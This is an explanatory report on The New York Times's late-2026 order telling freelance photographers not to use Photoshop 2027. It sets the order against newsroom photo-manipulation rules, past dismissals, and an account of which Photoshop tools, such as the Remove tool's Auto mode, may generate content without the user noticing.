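# The New York Times's bar on Photoshop 2027 for contributing photographers

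## What did The New York Times tell its photographers?

In late November 2026, The New York Times emailed its freelance photographers and told them not to use Adobe Photoshop 2027 on assignments for the paper. Photoshop 2027, released that month, is the newest yearly version of Adobe's picture-editing program. The order covers the first version, 28.0.0, and the updates that follow it. According to Brinsa's commentary on the case, *Your AI Policy Ends Where the Auto Setting Begins* (2026), the email was sent by two editors, Meaghan Looram, who directs photography at the paper, and Josh Haner, a deputy in its photo department. Graham James, a Times spokesperson, confirmed the order to the news sites The Verge and PetaPixel, which both reported it on 24 November.

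The order is provisional. Brinsa describes it as holding "at least for now", and Barlark's *Adobe Added So Much AI That The New York Times Told Photographers* (2026) quotes the email as saying "at this time". Barlark is a satirical site whose articles are written by an AI model, so its wording is weak evidence by itself. But *The New York Times tells photographers to avoid Photoshop 2027* (Secchi, 2026), a photographer's account from the day after the news broke, also describes the release as off-limits only "for now". Nobody has reported an end date or any condition Adobe would have to meet.

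Looram and Haner gave two reasons, and Slashdot's *NYT Warns Photographers Not To Update Photoshop Over AI Features* (2026) quotes both. The first is that some functions in the new release use generative AI, which creates new picture content, "in ways that may not be apparent to users". The second is that using those functions "can result in metadata", the information stored in an image file alongside the picture, "identifying photographs as AI-generated".

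Altering a picture and marking its file as AI-made are separate dangers. If a photographer brightens a face and the program, without being told to, adds skin that the camera never recorded, readers who trust the picture get a false idea of what was there, whether or not the change can be detected from the file. If the photographer uses a generative tool to remove a speck of sensor dust, the scene is unchanged, but the file may now carry an entry that marks the photograph as the work of AI.

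Press accounts differ over which danger the Times mainly had in mind. The Verge, in a passage that Slashdot reproduces, describes the aim as keeping AI metadata from inadvertently appearing in Times photographs. Cavling (2026), in *Världens mäktigaste tidning säger nej till nya Photoshop*, an article on the Swedish news site Realtid, describes it as keeping photographers from breaking the paper's editing rules by mistake. The statement from James that Cavling relays from PetaPixel is closer to Cavling's reading. It says the paper had learned that some functions use generative AI in ways that users may not find obvious, and the quoted part does not mention metadata. The email itself gives both reasons. Both dangers arise because photographers cannot always tell when a tool is generating content. If they could, they could avoid that tool, and with it both the altered picture and the misleading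 metadata.

The Times is not changing its support for metadata about a picture's history, according to a PetaPixel report cited by Brinsa. Brinsa also notes that the paper's parent company was a founding member of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that builds tools to show where an image came from and how people edited it.

### Whom the order covers

Contributing photographers are freelancers who take assignments from the Times. They commonly have other clients, and the order covers only their work for the Times. The trade magazine Editor and Publisher also reports this limit in its summary, *New York Times tells photographers to avoid latest Photoshop over AI concerns*. A freelancer can still edit a wedding in Photoshop 2027 but must use something older for Times assignments.

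It is unclear whether the order also applies to staff photographers. Some headlines, such as Gràffica's *¿Por qué The New York Times ha prohibido a sus fotógrafos utilizar* (2026), suggest that it covers all the paper's photographers. But the text of that Spanish article refers to contributors, as do the other detailed accounts.

The Times's general practice leaves it unclear whether staff photographers received the same instruction. Pugliese's *update nyt just sent a memo to all* reproduces a memo in which the Times asks outside contributors, including photographers, to meet the same standards as staff "as far as possible", because readers do not distinguish between the two groups. But in May 2026 the Times wrote separately to freelancers about AI, as Harrison Dupré reported in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers About AI*. It reminded them that all the writing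 and visuals they submit must come from human creativity and craft, and said that its in-house journalists have separate guidelines. Staff photographers may therefore have received their own instruction about Photoshop, but no report shows one.

### Version names and numbers

The New York Times's order covers Photoshop 2027, meaning version 28.0.0 and anything later in the 28 series. Adobe names each yearly release for the year ahead but numbers the versions on a separate scale. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (anoni.net community, 2026) lists Photoshop 2027 as version 28.0 and Photoshop 2026 as the versions beginning with 27. The figures after the first point count updates within a release, so a photographer whose copy reads 27.8 has a late update of Photoshop 2026 and may use it for the Times.

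The order covers future updates, so even if Adobe released one that made every generative step visible, contributing photographers would still have to wait for word from the Times. It is less clear whether the order covers next year's release. NEWSru.co.il's *The New York Times запретила своим фотографам использовать Photoshop 2027* (2026) describes the bar as covering Photoshop 2027 and later updates of that version, which would exclude a version 29. Brinsa's paraphrase, "every update after it", could be read to include one.

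The order also covers every feature in the release, whether or not it involves AI. Adobe's release notes for version 28.0 list faster opening and saving of large files, redesigned tool bars and custom placeholder text for any language, none of which adds anything to a photograph. The release expands Photoshop's generative features too. The anoni.net community names editing by text prompt, generative recomposition and upscaling, and a Remove tool that now takes out an object's shadow and reflection as well as the object. *《紐約時報》禁特約攝影師使用Photoshop 2027，憂新聞照片遭標記為AI生成* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), mentions a function for readjusting the light sources in a picture.

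Contributors may keep using earlier releases, according to NEWSru.co.il, if they follow the paper's editing standards, which allow little beyond minimal colour correction and careful cropping. Photoshop 2026 also has generative tools, and the anoni.net community warns that these too may leave an entry in the file. A contributor who uses either version to widen a news picture with invented background breaks the paper's rules.

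### Metadata and the two kinds of AI

A digital photograph is a grid of coloured points. Its file can also store metadata, which is information about the picture, such as when the photographer took it or how somebody later changed it in an editing program. People looking at the picture do not normally see the metadata, and changing the metadata does not change the picture. Two files can therefore look identical on a screen even if only one has metadata identifying it as AI-generated.

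This kind of entry is an AI record. Adobe's programs write it in the format of C2PA, an open standard for signed metadata about a file's origin and edits. An AI label is a visible notice that a website or app shows to readers, often because it detected an AI record in the file. Some coverage of the order calls both of them labels, which can wrongly suggest that Photoshop stamps a notice on the photograph. Looram and Haner wrote about the metadata record. Whether a reader sees a label depends on where the file ends up.

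Their phrase "AI-generated" is also harsher than an AI record has to be. Brinsa notes that Adobe's records can distinguish a picture generated entirely by AI from one that a person only modified with generative AI. A reader who sees "AI-generated" without that distinction could mistake a retouched news photograph for a fabricated one.

According to Adobe, the record is triggered by using a generative tool, an editing function that uses a generative AI model to make new picture content. NNA's *New tools in Photoshop elicit warning*, an article for newspaper staff, gives the example of a picture too narrow for its space on the page. Photoshop can widen it by creating more trees at the sides, or more buildings behind a family standing in New York.

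A non-generative AI feature uses machine learning to analyse or adjust what the camera recorded. One example is Select Details, which automatically isolates hair and facial features, as described in Digital Camera World's *Do we really need to replace the sky in your photos* (2025). The photographer can then darken or sharpen the hair alone, without the program adding any.

The difference is plain with trees and hair, but harder to see when a function looks like ordinary correction. Cavling imagines a photographer who, with the best of intentions, improves the light in a portrait and so lets the computer create information that the camera never registered. To the person editing, that may feel like just another familiar brightness adjustment. Cavling's example does not appear in the email, but it illustrates how generative AI could be used in a way that is not "apparent to users".

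The Verge is less definite than Adobe about which tools add an AI record to a photograph. According to Slashdot's excerpt, The Verge reported that even older options such as automated selection may now count as part of Adobe's AI suite, so photographs can end up with metadata indicating AI editing. Adobe's documentation, as summarised by 自由時報, limits the automatic record to qualifying generative tools and excludes traditional AI functions. If Adobe is right, a photographer who only selects a person's hair should get no AI record. Adobe's account of the intended behaviour deserves more weight than a journalist's general description because Adobe designed the feature, but tests are needed to establish whether the program always behaves as intended.

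### Dates, and what nobody has said

Adobe began adding C2PA metadata across its apps in August 2026, three months before it released Photoshop 2027, which added more generative functions. Because automatic AI records were already possible before that release, the metadata alone cannot explain why the Times set its cutoff at version 28.

The exact day Looram and Haner sent their email is uncertain. Deck (2026), *The New York Times prohibits Adobe Photoshop 2027 for freelance photographers*, is a short item that the journalism site Nieman Lab published at 9:55 a.m. New York time on Tuesday 24 November. It linked to a Threads post about the order by @peterbaker, so the email was public by then. Slashdot, which quotes the warning, links to the same post. Barlark says the Times sent the email that Tuesday, which would mean early that morning, but Monday is at least as plausible.

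Reports by Emma Roth in The Verge and by PetaPixel followed on the same Tuesday. By Thursday, news outlets in Taiwan, Israel and Sweden had carried the story, mostly based on those two reports. Nearly everything public about the order comes from the email and from what James told the two sites, so the other articles add little independent evidence.

Looram and Haner did not name a specific function, so photographers cannot comply with the order by avoiding one tool, and outsiders can only guess what prompted it. Brinsa observes that nobody has identified a Times photograph that one of these functions altered, or one that was mistaken for an AI-generated image. The Times may know of a case it has not made public, but the public evidence best fits Brinsa's description of the order as a precaution.

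Adobe had not answered questions from The Verge or PetaPixel when they published, and later accounts include no reply. The company has general documentation about its AI records, but this is not a response to the claim that users may not notice when Photoshop 2027 uses generative AI. The most recent accounts, from Gràffica on 1 December, Brinsa on 2 December and the anoni.net community on 4 December, all treated the Times's order as in force and reported no change to its scope.

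## What may a Times photographer do to a picture?

The New York Times wrote its main rule for news photographs long before picture editors had generative tools. The rule is in the newsroom's *Guidelines on Our Integrity*, which the paper quoted in a memo to freelancers that appears in Photo Editor's *NYTimes reminds freelance photographers no unauthorized alteration of photos* (2009). A picture that purports to depict reality must be "genuine in every way". Photographers may not add, remove, rearrange, reverse or distort people or objects in a scene. They may crop extraneous outer parts of the frame, and may adjust colour or grey tones only as far as clear and accurate reproduction requires.

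The guidelines compare this permitted toning to "burning" and "dodging" in the chemical darkroom, where people made prints by shining light through a negative onto light-sensitive paper. Burning darkened part of the print by giving it extra light, and dodging kept part of it lighter by blocking some of the light with a hand or a piece of card. Neither technique could add a person whom the film had not recorded.

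In 2025 the Times told readers that it does not "retouch or digitally manipulate" photographs, but may "make minimal adjustments to color" to reproduce them accurately. The Verge quoted this shorter version of the rule, and *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* repeats it.

Freelancers now have a separate rule on generative AI. In the May 2026 email that Harrison Dupré reported, the Times told them not to submit anything with content "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI tools, or anything they have put into such tools. This goes further than the integrity guidelines. "Enhanced" can cover a picture in which every person and object is still in place. Read literally, the ban on input would also bar a photographer from running a picture through a generative tool and then submitting the earlier version. According to Brinsa's summary, the paper allows no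 generative AI on news photographs and requires any use of AI to be disclosed to readers.

The Times does not object to generative AI in general. Sam Dolnick, a deputy managing editor, and Zach Seward, who directs the paper's AI projects, issued newsroom principles describing generative AI as "a tool in service of our mission" that can help journalists uncover the truth (reproduced in InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles*). Times reporters may therefore use AI in research, even though contributing photographers may not use generative tools on their pictures.

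The New York Times' ethics handbook, *Ethical Journalism*, gives department heads and ranking editors the authority to interpret and apply its rules, and lets them delegate that work. This probably explains how the photo department could bar Photoshop 2027 in November 2026 without announcing any change to the rules.

### Fashion, portraits and illustrations

The integrity guidelines cover pictures that purport to depict reality, which some pictures in the Times do not. The paper told freelancers in the 2009 memo that the ban on unauthorised alteration applied to every section, the Magazine and the website. But the guidelines quoted in the memo treat some sections and magazines separately.

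In 2013, readers and other journalists objected after Deborah Needleman, who edited the paper's style magazine, T, said that a cover model looked too thin and that she had considered adding some fat with Photoshop. Poynter (2013), the news site of a journalism institute, reported on the response by Margaret Sullivan, then the Times's public editor. Michele McNally, who ran the photo department, told Sullivan that the ban on altering news photographs was "inviolate". Fashion pictures were held to a different standard, and editors were "confident that readers know the difference". That may be true of people reading the print magazine, but it is less safe to assume of people who see the same picture on a phone, without the surrounding pages.

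Portraits are harder to judge because customs in the trade vary. Jeremy Garretson, a New York photographer quoted in BusinessGhana's *How Close Is That Photo to the Truth*, says that viewers should expect some truth in a portrait but that someone has probably retouched it, perhaps to remove blemishes. He follows a stricter standard when working as a photojournalist. A contributor who smooths skin for private clients cannot do the same in a news portrait for the Times, because that picture purports to show what the person looks like.

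An illustration expresses an idea and need not record an event. *NYT Defines Ethical Use of AI*, a secondhand summary of the paper's policy, presents labels as the way to tell readers whether they are looking at an illustration or a record of an event. A New York University committee made a similar proposal in 1994, suggesting an icon to distinguish photographs made with a lens from computer-generated images (Campbell 2014, *Integrity of the Image*, a study for the World Press Photo foundation). A label would not help a Times freelancer, however, because the May 2026 email covers all visuals, with no exception for illustrations.

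### The rules at other news organisations

News organisations largely agree about what photographers may do to a picture. Consumer Reports' *Photo Manipulation Policies* (2013) gathers 38 policies from newspapers, websites and professional bodies, including the Times. Campbell compared that collection with codes from Reuters, Hong Kong, the Philippines and Turkey, and found a consensus on how to handle news and documentary pictures. The policies differ mostly in how detailed they are.

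The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies pictures to papers worldwide, allows only the changes listed in its *Telling the Story*. Photographers may crop, dodge and burn, convert a picture to grayscale, and make normal adjustments to tone and colour. They may also remove sensor dust and scratches on scanned film or prints. As at the Times, these changes may go only as far as accurate reproduction requires. AP also prohibits altering photographs, video or audio with generative AI, as The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI* reports, but it lets journalists use accurately attributed AI-generated illustrations in news stories.

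Reuters, another international agency, sets rules for individual tools. In an account that CBS News published, Reuters said its photographers may use Photoshop's cloning tool, which copies one part of a picture over another, only to remove dust. They adjust contrast with the levels, curves and saturation controls, and use colour balance to match what the eye would have seen.

Two blogs reproduce more detailed instructions that appear to come from Reuters. In *The use of Photoshop* (2015), the ban extends to healing and brush tools, again with sensor dust as the sole exception, and the cloning brush must stay below a radius of 100 pixels. Photographers should leave even basic lightening and darkening to the picture desk where they can, because tone is hard to judge on a laptop screen in the field. Sterile Eye's *Rules of Manipulation* (2011) gives exact settings for permitted sharpening and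 forbids "auto levels", a command that lets the program choose the correction. The list gives no reason for the ban, but it shows that at least one set of newsroom rules restricted automatic corrections long before they involved generative AI.

The table compares the three organisations. "Not named" means the rules described here do not mention the practice, so a photographer has to apply the general principle.

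| Practice | The Times | Associated Press | Reuters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Allowed, to omit extraneous outer parts | Allowed | Allowed |
| Toning | Minimal, for accuracy | Minimal, for accuracy | Allowed, but not to excess |
| Sensor dust | Not named | May be removed | May be removed |
| Skin blemishes | No retouching of news pictures | Removal not on the list of accepted changes | No cloning or healing |
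| Noise reduction | Not named | Not on the list of accepted changes | Not named |
| Enlargement | Not named | Not on the list of accepted changes | Resizing allowed; AI enlargement not named |
| Generative tools | Barred for freelancers | Barred for altering photographs | Older rule against additions and deletions |

The Reuters rules in the table predate generative tools. They plainly prohibit using one to add or remove an object, but they don't make clear how the agency now treats subtler AI functions.

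The National Press Photographers Association (NPPA), an American professional body, has no column because its statement of principle sets a general test and lists no tools. The statement says it is wrong to alter a photograph's content "in any way that deceives the public", according to CUNY's *Photo Ethics*, a teaching page from a New York journalism school. The NPPA adopted that test because digital editing could make changes that were "virtually undetectable", a concern that RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation* also repeats. A general test does not go out of date when Adobe adds a tool, but a photographer on deadline has to judge what would deceive people, and two honest photographers may judge differently.

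Many newsrooms leave less to judgement. According to the Online News Association's *Photos and video*, they forbid removing even background details unrelated to the subject, and some do not let photographers correct red eye, the glow a flash produces in the pupils. The association warns that more lenient outlets risk altering increasingly important parts of a picture, until people stop believing their pictures at all.

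### Recorded light and invented content

These rules all distinguish between changing how recorded light looks and changing what the picture contains. AP made this point in 1990, as it switched to digital processing. In a policy memo republished by Nieman Reports, its photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, wrote that electronic imaging might raise new questions but "the answers all come from old values".

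A digital camera's sensor measures the light at millions of points, and the file stores those measurements as numbers. Brightening a picture raises the numbers by a rule, such as lifting dark values more than light ones, so each point still depends on the light that reached it. Cloning replaces the numbers at one spot with numbers from another. A generative tool replaces them with values that a model has calculated to look plausible, so that spot no longer shows what the camera recorded.

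Sensor dust does not quite fit this account. A speck blocks light, so the camera can't record the scene behind it well, and a photographer who removes the speck has to fill the gap from the surrounding area, which strictly speaking adds new content. AP and Reuters accept this because the dust was in the camera, not the scene. The same tool could remove an equally small pimple from a politician's chin, but the pimple was part of the scene. So the rules depend partly on technique and partly on whether the thing removed belonged to the scene.

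In *Real photographs*, a blogger recalls asking an AP photographer whether he was allowed to edit a picture in Photoshop. The photographer said he could do anything he could have done in a darkroom. Taken literally, that rule permits too much, because darkroom workers could also combine negatives and paint people out. The Times's guidelines avoid this problem by naming only burning and dodging.

The blogger also objects that every photograph is manipulated, since the photographer chooses the framing and the focus. This is true, and a photographer may even crop out a bystander at the edge of the frame, though not erase the same person from the middle. But people know that a photograph shows one view from one place, and they do not expect somebody to have rebuilt part of that view.

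Toning can also change a picture's content if it goes far enough. One participant in a Poynter discussion (2003) observed that "anything you push far enough will eliminate detail", in a darkroom or on a computer. Patrick Schneider, a photographer at The Charlotte Observer, darkened parts of several pictures until some had no background left (Booraem, 2005). Contest officials revoked three of his awards because they judged that the darkening had altered the editorial content.

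The Observer then put its rules in writing, and Poynter's *Charlotte Observer Photo Correction/Editing Guidelines* (2003) reproduces them. They forbid photographers to eliminate or aggressively tone a background "under any circumstance", or to change the colours of the original scene. In 2006 the Observer dismissed Schneider for turning a brownish-grey morning sky deep red in a picture of a firefighter. Nobody had added or removed an object, so the case shows that a colour change alone can get a photographer dismissed.

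### Noise reduction and enlargement

Noise is random speckle in digital photographs, especially those taken in poor light. It is a measurement error, so removing it seems as innocent as removing dust. Hogan takes this view in *Assist versus Generate*, describing noise as something that masks the underlying reality and that AI can help remove.

The difficulty is that the software has to estimate the detail hidden by noise. Traditional noise reduction averages neighbouring points, which smooths out the speckle but also blurs fine detail. An AI version typically uses a model trained on many pairs of noisy and clean pictures to predict what a clean version of a new picture would look like. The prediction may be very good if the camera recorded a faint but usable pattern, but if noise has swamped the pattern, the model falls back on what such things usually look like and may produce eyelashes,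 brickwork or lettering that is sharp but wrong. Some photographers therefore regard a picture processed this way as an artificial creation.

Both views can be right about different parts of one photograph. Removing speckle from an empty night sky doesn't mislead readers, but if the same operation makes an unreadable number plate readable, the number is invented. A rule that allowed or banned all "AI noise reduction" would treat these two edits the same way. Under a rule based on the result, photographers would have to check details they may have no way to check.

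The Times's published rules do not make clear whether photographers may use noise reduction. The integrity guidelines could allow light noise reduction as an adjustment for clear reproduction. The May 2026 email is stricter and bars content "enhanced" by generative AI. The answer then depends largely on whether a particular noise reducer counts as generative, and software makers do not all use that word the same way.

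AI enlargement is harder to defend. Doubling a picture's width and height gives it four times as many pixels, and the camera recorded at most a quarter of them. Ordinary resizing fills the gaps by blending neighbouring values, which softens the picture but adds no new features. AI enlargement adds texture and edges that the model predicts, so a distant face may look clearer without being any closer to the real one.

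The World Press Photo foundation, which runs a leading photojournalism contest, has faced similar questions. In November 2023 it proposed allowing AI-generated images in one category, Open Format. Photojournalists protested, and within days the foundation banned both generative fill and fully generated images from that category, as it already had from its others, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *World press photo contest generative ai rules guidelines* (2023). It treated AI enhancement tools separately. The foundation also worked on ethical standards for AI with a group that included representatives of the NPPA and the Magnum Photos agency.

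### What a breach can cost

A photographer can lose a job over a composite even if everything in it is real. On 1 April 2003 the Los Angeles Times fired Brian Walski, a staff photographer covering the invasion of Iraq, for combining two photographs of a British soldier directing Iraqi civilians, taken moments apart. Walski used the soldier's gesture from one frame and the better arrangement of the crowd from the other. The composite ran on the front page before someone at another newspaper noticed that several civilians appeared in it twice. Booraem includes the dismissal among the profession's warning cases.

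Freelancers have less protection. In August 2006 Reuters stopped working with Adnan Hajj, a freelance photographer in Lebanon, after bloggers spotted repeated patterns in the smoke over Beirut in one of Hajj's pictures. Somebody had used cloning to make the smoke thicker and darker. Hajj denied intending to deceive anyone and said the marks came from trying to remove dust in bad light. Reuters found a second altered picture and withdrew all of Hajj's photographs, about 920, from sale.

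The following January, Reuters's editor-in-chief, David Schlesinger, promised more Photoshop training, a reorganised editing operation and new rules, according to Reviewed's *Reuters Issues New Photoshop Rules for Photographers*. The agency also appointed a new head of Middle East photography. If Hajj's explanation was honest, he made a mistake in a permitted repair while working on a poor screen, the kind of accident that strict limits on cloning are meant to prevent.

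In 2009, the Times's magazine published a photo essay by Edgar Martins, a freelancer based in England. The magazine told readers in the introduction that Martins worked "without digital manipulation", and the contract required unaltered images. After a reader noticed that one picture looked altered, editors questioned Martins and concluded that most of the pictures did not entirely match the scenes they seemed to show. They removed the whole essay from the website. By early September, the paper had sent its freelancers the memo reminding them that the ban also covered the magazine.

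## Which Photoshop functions can use generative AI unnoticed?

Adobe's documentation makes it hard for photographers who want to keep generative AI out of news pictures to tell which Photoshop functions use it. The most complete list is Adobe's *Creative Cloud Generative AI features* (2026), last updated on 12 November. It includes the Remove tool, Relight and Enhance edge, whose names don't indicate that they use AI. Adobe's overview of generative features in the Photoshop help pages omits all three.

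The catalogue has gaps too. It omits Generative Recompose, although Adobe's release notes describe it as using generative AI to reposition subjects and adapt the background when a picture changes shape. A function's absence from the catalogue is some evidence that it doesn't use generative AI, but not proof.

Photographers can't reliably identify generative functions by looking for the word "AI" either. Adobe's "ultimate list" of AI features includes the Spot Healing Brush, an old tool for removing blemishes, and even Smart Objects, containers that protect part of a document from permanent changes.

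The table sorts the functions a news photographer might use. "Ambiguous" means that a photographer could mistake the function for ordinary correction, or that the program may use generative AI without the photographer choosing it.

| Function | Group | Does Adobe call it generative? | In Photoshop 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Fill, Generative Expand | Openly generative | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt to edit | Openly generative | Yes | Yes, from 27.10 |
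| Generative restyle | Openly generative | Yes | No |
| Generative Recompose | Openly generative | Yes | No |
| Remove tool | Ambiguous | Depends on the mode | Yes |
| Removing an object's shadow and reflection with it | Ambiguous | Yes | No |
| Generative Upscale | Ambiguous | Yes | Yes |
| AI Denoise, AI Sharpen | Ambiguous | Yes | Yes |
| Relight | Ambiguous | Yes | No |
| Enhance edge | Ambiguous | Yes | Yes, in a late update |
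| Remove reflections | Unclear | Not in the catalogue | Yes |
| Preserve Details 2.0 (enlargement) | Unclear | Only "AI" | Yes |
| Content-Aware Fill, Spot Healing Brush | Non-generative | Only "AI" | Yes |
| Clone Stamp, Curves, Light adjustment layer, ordinary selections | Non-generative | No | Yes |

Photographers know they are using AI when they choose an openly generative function, but they may not notice how much it changes. With Prompt to edit, the photographer types an instruction and Photoshop changes the whole picture to match. Generative restyle adds a slider for making the change stronger or weaker. Glyn Dewis, a long-time Photoshop user, describes in his blog post *Who is Photoshop for now?* how he asked for weather effects and got back a completely new version of the picture, with shifts in perspective and "subtle facial alterations".

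The functions at the other end of the table include Curves, which changes brightness and colour by a fixed rule, and ordinary selections, which only mark where a later edit will apply. The Light adjustment layer, added in version 27.10, has six tone sliders and needs no AI, according to Nace's *How to Use the New Light Adjustment Layer in Photoshop* (2026).

### The Remove tool and its modes

A careful photographer is most likely to use generative AI unknowingly through the Remove tool. The user paints over or circles something unwanted, and Photoshop fills the area. Adobe's help page describes three modes, which the user selects from a menu. "Generative AI is on" always uses generative AI, "Generative AI is off" never does, and under "Auto (May use generative AI)", Photoshop automatically chooses whether to use it.

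The most detailed public account of how Auto decides is *Generative AI in the Remove Tool for Photoshop (Beta)*, a 2024 post to beta testers by Stotzner, a senior product manager at Adobe. Stotzner wrote that the tool could use Firefly, Adobe's family of generative models, for an area of any size, depending on its analysis of the object, and would also use it for areas "greater than 1000px". Stotzner did not say whether that figure measured area or width. If it meant area, a square 32 pixels on each side, about 0.004 per cent of a 24-megapixel photograph, would exceed it. The rule may have changed since, because in April 2025 Adobe announced a new generative model made for this tool (*Remove Button/Tool*, 2025).

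In that early version, Photoshop set the tool to Auto by default for users who had accepted Adobe's terms for Firefly and to "never" for those who had declined. A photographer who had once agreed to the terms to try another generative function would therefore have started in Auto. Adobe's current help page does not give a default, so it is unclear whether version 28.0 works the same way.

The Remove tool can work without any of the clues that other generative functions usually leave. Many of those functions use generative credits, an allowance that comes with a subscription, and many need an internet connection. Their results often appear on a new layer, one of the stacked sheets on which Photoshop keeps separate parts of an edit. Ordinary removals do not currently use credits, according to Adobe's catalogue. Stotzner told testers that the Remove tool would put new pixels on the layer already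 in use, as it did before it had generative AI. There is now an option to put them on a separate layer.

The internet connection used to be a better clue to whether Photoshop was using generative AI. One tester in Stotzner's thread noticed that Auto failed offline whenever Photoshop tried to use it. But version 27.7, released on 19 May 2026, lets people download the generative model and run it on their own computers without a connection, as Glyn Dewis' *Photoshop's NEW On-Device AI Remove Tool* explains. The computer must be powerful. On a Mac, Adobe asks for an M1 Pro chip or later and at least 24 GB of memory.

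Other kinds of AI may still run when generative AI is turned off. In his guide to the on-device model, Dewis says this mode uses algorithms like those of Content-Aware Fill, an older Photoshop function that fills a gap from its surroundings. A tester who asked whether it still used machine learning was told that machine learning is one form of AI and generative AI another, and that the setting excludes the generative kind. Another tester complained that an unwanted object appeared even with AI off. That is a single complaint about an early version, but Adobe's help page does not explain what method the tool uses in this mode. The setting excludes what Adobe calls generative AI, but it does not guarantee that every pixel is copied from the photograph.

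Since version 28.0, the Remove tool also detects and removes the traces an object leaves around it, which Adobe says include shadows, reflections, ripples, smoke and footprints. In earlier generative versions, if the user forgot to select a shadow, Photoshop could generate something to cast it, such as a chair or a frightening person. CreativePro's *Tidying Up a Photo with the Remove Tool in Photoshop* describes a pink guinea pig appearing during a live demonstration in 2025.

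The upgrade solves a problem for advertising photographers, but one stroke can now change parts of a picture that the photographer did not paint over. Adobe's catalogue lists it as a premium generative feature, separate from ordinary removal, so it should at least use credits. Adobe does not explain in the release notes whether Auto can trigger it.

### A dust spot in a street scene

Sensor dust is the only thing that both AP and Reuters expressly let photographers remove. The Remove tool, which sits beside the healing brushes in the toolbar, is a natural choice for the job. It can also search a picture for distractions, and *Remote Tool* (Willmore, 2026) lists "Spots and dust" among the categories.

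Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a street, and a speck on the sensor leaves a dark spot about 40 pixels wide on a brick wall next to a shop sign.

With the Clone Stamp, the photographer picks a clean stretch of wall as the source and paints over the spot. The tool copies from the source, so every new pixel comes from bricks that the photographer chose and could point to afterwards. The risk is that a crack in the source will appear twice.

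Non-generative removal tools select the source pixels automatically instead of letting the photographer choose them. Most older retouching tools sample and reuse the surrounding pixels, as Digital Camera World's *Discover the new AI-powered Remove tool in Lightroom and Adobe Camera Raw* (2024) explains. If a photographer removes an object in front of a brick wall, the new bricks come from elsewhere on the same wall, perhaps blended from several places. The photographer may not be able to tell which places, but the camera recorded the source material.

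In generative removal, a model calculates new bricks and mortar using the surrounding wall and patterns it learned from other pictures during training. The new pixels do not come from any particular place in the photograph. The repair may well be the neatest of the three, but if the spot touches the last letter of the shop sign, the model might complete the letter wrongly. Similarly, when one of Stotzner's testers selected a dog's collar for removal, the tool tried to replace it with a collar of a different design.

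None of these methods recovers what was behind the speck. If the speck covered a small bullet hole in the wall, all three would erase it. Copying can only repeat something already in the photograph, while a generative model can add something that was never in front of the camera. On plain brick this difference hardly matters to a reader, although generative removal may also leave an AI record in the file.

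A round spot 40 pixels wide covers about 1,250 pixels. If Stotzner's threshold measured area and still applies, the Remove tool set to Auto would use generative AI on this ordinary speck.

### How diffusion fills a gap

Inpainting fills a missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest. Many image generators do this with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a picture. Adobe's help pages don't describe how the Remove tool works internally, so what follows describes the general method, not Adobe's particular model.

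Developers train a diffusion model by spoiling pictures on purpose. They take a clean picture, x₀, and mix it with random noise, ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here t is the step number, and aₜ falls from nearly 1, where the picture is almost clean, to nearly 0, where it is almost all noise. When aₜ is 0.25, for example, the mixture is 0.5 times the picture plus about 0.87 times the noise. The model receives only the mixture and has to estimate the noise. To do this well, it has to learn a lot about what bricks, faces and letters usually look like, which it does by training on a huge number of pictures.

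To fill a gap, the program uses the trained model in reverse:

1. It turns the photographer's brushstroke into a mask, a map showing which pixels to replace and which to keep.
2. It fills the masked area with random noise.
3. It gives the model the noisy area, the mask and the surrounding picture. The model estimates how much of each value in the gap is noise.
4. The program subtracts some of that noise and runs the model again on the result. It may repeat this dozens of times. The early rounds settle broad shapes and colours, and the later ones settle fine texture.
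5. It puts the finished patch into the photograph, usually blending the edges, and leaves the pixels outside the mask as they were.

To save computing time, many systems carry out the middle steps on a compressed version of the picture, then convert the result back into pixels.

A different starting noise usually gives a different patch, so generative tools can offer several versions of the same repair. According to CreativePro, Photoshop's Remove button, a shortcut that appears when the user selects an area, receives three versions from Adobe's server and shows only the one the software rates best. All three may fit the wall, but if they differ, at most one can match the real bricks.

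Patch copying starts from the same gap but uses no information from other pictures. The program takes a small, only partly known square at the edge of the gap, perhaps seven pixels wide. It then searches the rest of the photograph for the square whose pixels best match the known part. A common measure of the mismatch is the sum of the squared differences, Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)², where pᵢ and qᵢ are the values of corresponding pixels. The program copies the best match into the gap and works inwards until it has filled it. More refined versions repeat the search several times and average overlapping squares.

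This method can also give a building an extra window or repeat a face in a crowd, and on complicated backgrounds it often leaves visible repeats or smears. According to Adobe's retouching tutorial, trying Content-Aware Fill again may produce a different result. The important difference from a diffusion model is that this method copies its material from the original photograph, where somebody could in principle find the source of each piece.

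Adobe blurs this distinction when it writes that AI in Content-Aware Fill can "generate a natural-looking result" by analysing the surrounding area. The wording is fair in everyday English, but a photographer trying to obey a ban on generative AI could easily read it as a warning about a tool that the catalogue does not list as generative.

### Enhance edge and other misleading names

Enhance edge appears to use generative AI, though its name doesn't indicate this. In its release notes, Adobe presents the function as a way to "refine selections", and selecting part of a picture adds nothing to the image. But Adobe also says that the function uses "RGBA diffusion". RGBA stands for red, green, blue and alpha (a pixel's opacity), so the phrase suggests a model that generates both colour and transparency.

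Adobe made Enhance edge to clean up the edges of cutouts. When somebody cuts a person out of a picture taken against a blue sky, a thin blue halo often remains around the hair. The function replaces this contaminated edge with a clean one. Durocher (2026), a community manager at Adobe, calls it a generative AI feature in *We are happy to introduce Enhance Edge is available in Beta*. He adds that it can run on any layer mask, so photographers may come across it without making a cutout.

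Fstoppers' *The Automatic Halo Fix in Photoshop, Tested on Real Hair* reports that the Photoshop teacher Unmesh Dinda tried an early version of Enhance edge and found that the mask was identical, pixel for pixel, before and after. The tool had generated new detail inside the selection, expanding the strands of hair to cover the halo, without improving the selection itself, so Dinda called the name misleading. On a high-resolution portrait, it made crisp strands look mushy. Dinda also found that it could make thin hair look thicker, which is useful for a shampoo advertisement but wrong for a news portrait.

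Still, a photographer would be more likely to notice Enhance edge than a removal in Auto. The name "Enhance edge" doesn't suggest anything unusual, but in the early version the function used 20 credits, needed an internet connection and put its result on a new layer.

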